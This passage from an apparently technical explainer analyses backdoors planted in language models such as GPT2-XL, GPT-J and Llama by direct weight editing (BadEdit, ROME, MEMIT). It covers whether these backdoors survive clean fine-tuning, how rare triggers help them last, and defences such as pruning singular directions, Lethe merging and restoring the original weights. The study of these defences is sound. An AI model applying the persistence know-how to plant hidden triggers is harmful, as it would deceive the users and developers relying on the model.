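The earlier two-dimensional edit, with rows (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), adds 5 to the second output for the trigger key (3, 4). Suppose later training adds a matrix with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0). This added matrix outputs zero for the trigger key, so the backdoor works as before. But, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, the weight difference no longer shows which direction belongs to the trigger.

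Suppose instead that training cancels 40 percent of the edit. The trigger now adds only 3, which may be too little to change the model's answer. But the difference still has rank one, and its row still points along the trigger key.

### BadEdit after clean training

Li and colleagues tested whether the behavior survives by planting BadEdit triggers in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, then training all the weights on clean data for three epochs. For the two classification tasks they used each task's own training set, and for the other two they used Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, before and after this training for BadEdit and two fine-tuning attacks. The second, Logit Anchoring, trains on poisoned data while keeping the model's output scores close to a clean model's.

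| Model and task | Clean training data | BadEdit | BadNet | Logit Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, SST-2 | Film reviews | 100 → 100 | 73.65 → 22.17 | 54.68 → 29.26 |
| GPT2-XL, AGNews | News stories | 99.95 → 99.91 | 30.77 → 3.49 | 84.84 → 34.71 |
| GPT2-XL, facts | Instructions | 99.84 → 99.92 | 66.64 → 0 | 91.57 → 50.60 |
| GPT2-XL, opinions | Instructions | 96.40 → 82.50 | 98.05 → 14.42 | 88.54 → 19.29 |
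| GPT-J, SST-2 | Film reviews | 100 → 89.34 | 95.02 → 0 | 90.13 → 43.71 |
| GPT-J, AGNews | News stories | 100 → 85.13 | 0 → 0 | 86.88 → 17.96 |
| GPT-J, facts | Instructions | 99.97 → 99.85 | 41.77 → 0 | 88.46 → 37.59 |
| GPT-J, opinions | Instructions | 96.92 → 84.39 | 95.46 → 11.46 | 96.15 → 13.71 |

BadEdit clearly outlasted the other two attacks here, but all three used only 15 examples, and some of the fine-tuning backdoors barely worked even before further training. Li and colleagues also trained much stronger versions on full training sets but don't report how well those survived. The results therefore don't show that edited backdoors generally outlast trained ones.

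Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) later showed in *Lethe* that clean fine-tuning can remove a BadEdit trigger. They edited the same three layers of GPT2-XL and then fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews, which cut attack success from 98.4 to 1.5 percent. Both teams trained for three epochs, but Chen and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0002, ten times Li and colleagues' rate. The higher rate is the most likely reason for the disagreement, though the batch sizes also differed. The same fine-tuning was much less effective against a backdoor planted in GPT2-XL with ROME, which still succeeded 69.4 percent of the time, down from 99.5 percent.

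### What a rare trigger protects against

Li and colleagues recommend rare words and phrases as triggers, partly so that clean training won't eliminate the backdoor. The algebra supports this. A gradient step on a clean text with key q adds an error vector e times qᵀ to the matrix, which changes the output for the trigger key k by:

e (qᵀk)

If the trigger never appears in the training data, no example directly corrects the model's response to it. The response changes only to the extent that the trigger's key overlaps with ordinary keys. A common word such as "love" would appear in many clean reviews with the right label, and each of them would train the model against the backdoor. Li and colleagues tried common words as triggers but report no results for them after clean training, so this prediction remains untested.

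A rare trigger also can't protect the edit from changes in other layers. Full fine-tuning alters the earlier layers, which produce the trigger's key, and the later layers, which turn the edited layer's output into an answer.

### Factual edits fade unevenly

Studies of factual edits suggest that a model can forget an edit during fine-tuning even when the training data doesn't mention the edit's subject. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 50 false facts in GPT-2 XL and then fine-tuned it on unrelated data. The model forgot more of the planted facts than of the facts it had learned in pretraining. It recalled about 80 percent of the pretrained facts both before and after fine-tuning. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because Wen and Zhang chose pretrained facts that the model already recalled with high confidence.

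ROME edits lasted best when the new training data consisted of short factual statements like those used for the edit. BadEdit's edits may have lasted for a similar reason, since the clean film reviews and news stories that Li and colleagues used for further training probably had the same prompt format and answer words as the examples used to make the edit.

*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study, covering 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. These are the percentage success rates for 100 MEMIT edits on zsRE before and after training on commonsense questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately.

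| Model | Before | After LoRA or DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 80.00 | 58.4 | 81.16 |
| GPT-J | 99.07 | 88.8–89.9 | 97.95 |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.03 | 72.0–76.3 | 22.67 |

Full fine-tuning erased most of the edits in Llama 2 but almost none in the two GPT models, so the amount of training alone doesn't predict whether an edit will last. The table combines LoRA and DoRA because the paper's tables are inconsistent about which figures belong to which method.

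Some edits that failed at first began to work after fine-tuning. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT2-XL, the success rate rose from 77.85 to 81.22 percent. A defender therefore can't assume that a failed edit found in a checkpoint will stay harmless.

AlphaEdit's changes were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits in Llama 2, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's success rate by 35.37 points and MEMIT's by 9.73. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can freely overwrite the null space, where AlphaEdit stores its changes. That explanation is doubtful for plain gradient descent, which changes a matrix only along the keys of its training texts and so should not alter unused directions. It is more plausible for LoRA, whose first matrix starts with random rows that can overlap with those directions.

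The two studies also differ on which layers matter. Wen and Zhang fine-tuned five neighboring layers at a time and found that ROME edits survived least well when the five included the edited layer. When they trained only the layers after layer 40, the edits lasted as well as pretrained facts. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the edited layers removed edits effectively, but that training all the other layers removed more edits than training the whole model. These results are compatible because changing every other layer disturbs the computation around an edit far more than changing five does.

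### How much of the trace is left

Neither study measured the trace in the weights, but training only the unedited layers must leave it intact. The edited matrices don't change, so subtracting the base model's weights from them produces the same difference as before, even if the model has stopped giving the planted answer. The same is true of LoRA if it adapts only attention matrices.

Full fine-tuning does blur the trace, and Li and colleagues' settings allow a rough estimate of how much. SST-2 has 67,349 training examples, so three epochs in batches of 32 take about 6,300 steps. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step. If the steps were in random directions, each weight would drift by about:

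0.00002 × √6,300 ≈ 0.0016

For a GPT2-XL matrix, the earlier threshold of 57 times the noise then comes to about 0.09. An edit with a singular value well above that would still stand out from random drift. A learning rate ten times higher would raise the threshold to about 0.9 for the same number of steps. Real training also creates strong directions, so these thresholds are minimums. BadEdit's singular values haven't been published, so we don't know whether its trace would exceed them.

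### Removing the strongest directions

A defender without the base model can try to remove an edit by deleting the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues developed this method, which also provides the detection test described earlier. It requires no training and no knowledge of the edited fact, but the defender has to know which matrix was edited.

The test used 310 ROME edits and measured how often the model's next token matched the original model's and how often the planted answer remained.

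| Model | Original answer after removing one direction | Best recovery of the original answer | Directions removed for the best result | Planted answer remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% | 11 | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% | 14 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 15 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% | 13 | 26.1% |

In Llama 3, about 14 percent of the answers matched neither the original nor the planted one. The two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. The edited matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 1.8), maps the key (3, 4) to (3, 9), while the original matrix mapped it to (3, 4). Deleting the edited matrix's strongest direction changes the output to about (0.98, −0.21). This removes the planted value and much of the original one, because that direction combined the edit with part of the original matrix. Real matrices have thousands of directions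 and lose a much smaller share of their content, but the same mixing occurs.

Some of the remaining gap comes from strict scoring. In one GPT2-XL example, the original model output "soccer player" for David Beckham and the repaired model output "footballer", which counts as a failure.

The repair seems to do little damage to the model's other abilities. Repaired Llama 3 models performed about as well as the edited ones on six language and knowledge tests, although Youssef and colleagues did not compare the repaired models with the unedited model.

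MEMIT edits were harder to reverse. The best recovery was 54.9 percent in Qwen2.5, with 33 directions removed from each edited matrix, and 74.8 percent in Mistral-7B, with 54 removed. After a batch of 1,000 edits, the best recovery fell to 47 percent in Qwen2.5 and 67 percent in Mistral.

Mao and colleagues state that edits to a model's parameters are difficult to revert without the original weights. That fits the results for Qwen2.5, but ROME edits to GPT2-XL are easier to revert than they claim. They tested reversal only on in-context edits.

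### What removing a BadEdit trigger would take

These reversal tests all used facts rather than triggers. A BadEdit change has rank at most 30 in each edited matrix, but deleting the 30 strongest directions from each one might not remove the backdoor. A single MEMIT edit has rank one in each matrix, yet the best results required deleting dozens of directions, because the edit was mixed with strong directions that were already there. The weaker parts of a BadEdit change could lie well below the 30 strongest directions.

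The defender may not have to remove the whole edit. If a few directions produce most of its effect, as the formula suggests, weakening those might be enough to stop the edit from changing the answer. But correcting only two of the three edited layers would leave about a third of the intended shift.

Removing too many directions also makes recovery worse. In GPT2-XL, recovery from edits made with MEND, which uses a trained network to compute its changes, was highest after removing one direction, at 74.4 percent, and fell to 19.8 percent after removing three. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't decide when to stop by measuring attack success.

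### Purification methods tested on BadEdit

Chen and colleagues compared their defense, Lethe, with eight others. The table gives their results for BadEdit on SST-2. Each cell shows, as percentages, attack success followed by accuracy on clean reviews. DeepSeek-R1 here is a 7-billion-parameter version based on Qwen2.5.

| Remedy | GPT2-XL | Llama 2 7B | DeepSeek-R1 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 / 87.3 | 100 / 71.8 | 100 / 75.5 |
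| Wanda (removes the least important weights) | 91.7 / 77.9 | 67.6 / 73.2 | 54.6 / 76.7 |
| Fine-pruning (removes inactive channels, then fine-tunes) | 26.7 / 88.0 | 31.6 / 70.0 | 31.1 / 77.7 |
| NAD (imitates the attention of a cleaned copy) | 7.8 / 97.2 | 43.5 / 70.3 | 49.1 / 70.1 |
| BEEAR (trains against simulated triggers) | 2.2 / 93.9 | 5.5 / 88.4 | 13.1 / 78.2 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 1.5 / 92.0 | 4.6 / 88.7 | 7.7 / 90.6 |
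| Lethe | 0 / 86.3 | 1.6 / 82.0 | 1.3 / 82.0 |

Wanda's poor results are unsurprising, since it deletes weights that contribute little to the output and a working edit contributes a lot. Lethe was the most effective at removing the edit, but plain fine-tuning was nearly as effective and left the models more accurate on clean reviews than Lethe did.

Lethe trains the clean pretrained model through LoRA on a small set of clean examples, then merges the result with the suspect model. It also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt. Merging alone reduced attack success to between 0 and 3.9 percent in these three models, while the definitions alone left it at about 90 percent.

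If the suspect model is the base W plus an edit Δ, and clean training adds L, a simple weighted average gives:

W + (1 − t)Δ + tL

Here t is the clean model's share. Lethe's default merging formula follows an arc instead of a straight line, but the result should be almost the same for two models this similar. Merging shrinks the edit until it no longer changes the answer, but doesn't remove it. Subtracting W from the merged model should still leave a weakened copy of Δ, mixed with the changes from clean training.

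The figures for lost ability are incomplete. For BadEdit, Chen and colleagues measured accuracy only on the task the clean examples came from. Training on those examples could raise the score even if the merge made the model worse at other tasks.

### Restoring the original matrices

Lethe requires the clean pretrained model, and a defender who has that model may not need Lethe. If a BadEdit attack is the only change, copying back the original two or three matrices removes it completely and restores the base model without any loss of ability. This takes no training or examples. Chen and colleagues did not compare Lethe with this remedy.

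In their scenario, a customer sends a pretrained model to an outside company for fine-tuning and gets it back with both useful training and a backdoor. Going back to the pretrained model would remove the backdoor but also discard the training the customer paid for. Restoring only the edited matrices would keep the training in all the others, but the layers were trained to work together, so the swap could reduce performance, and none of these studies measures by how much.

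A more selective repair would delete directions from the weight difference instead of from the edited matrix. In the two-dimensional example, the difference contains only the edit, so deleting its one direction restores the original output of (3, 4) exactly. In a fine-tuned model, the defender would first have to identify which strong direction belongs to the edit, since Abro and Tahir's results suggest the others hold most of what the fine-tuning added.
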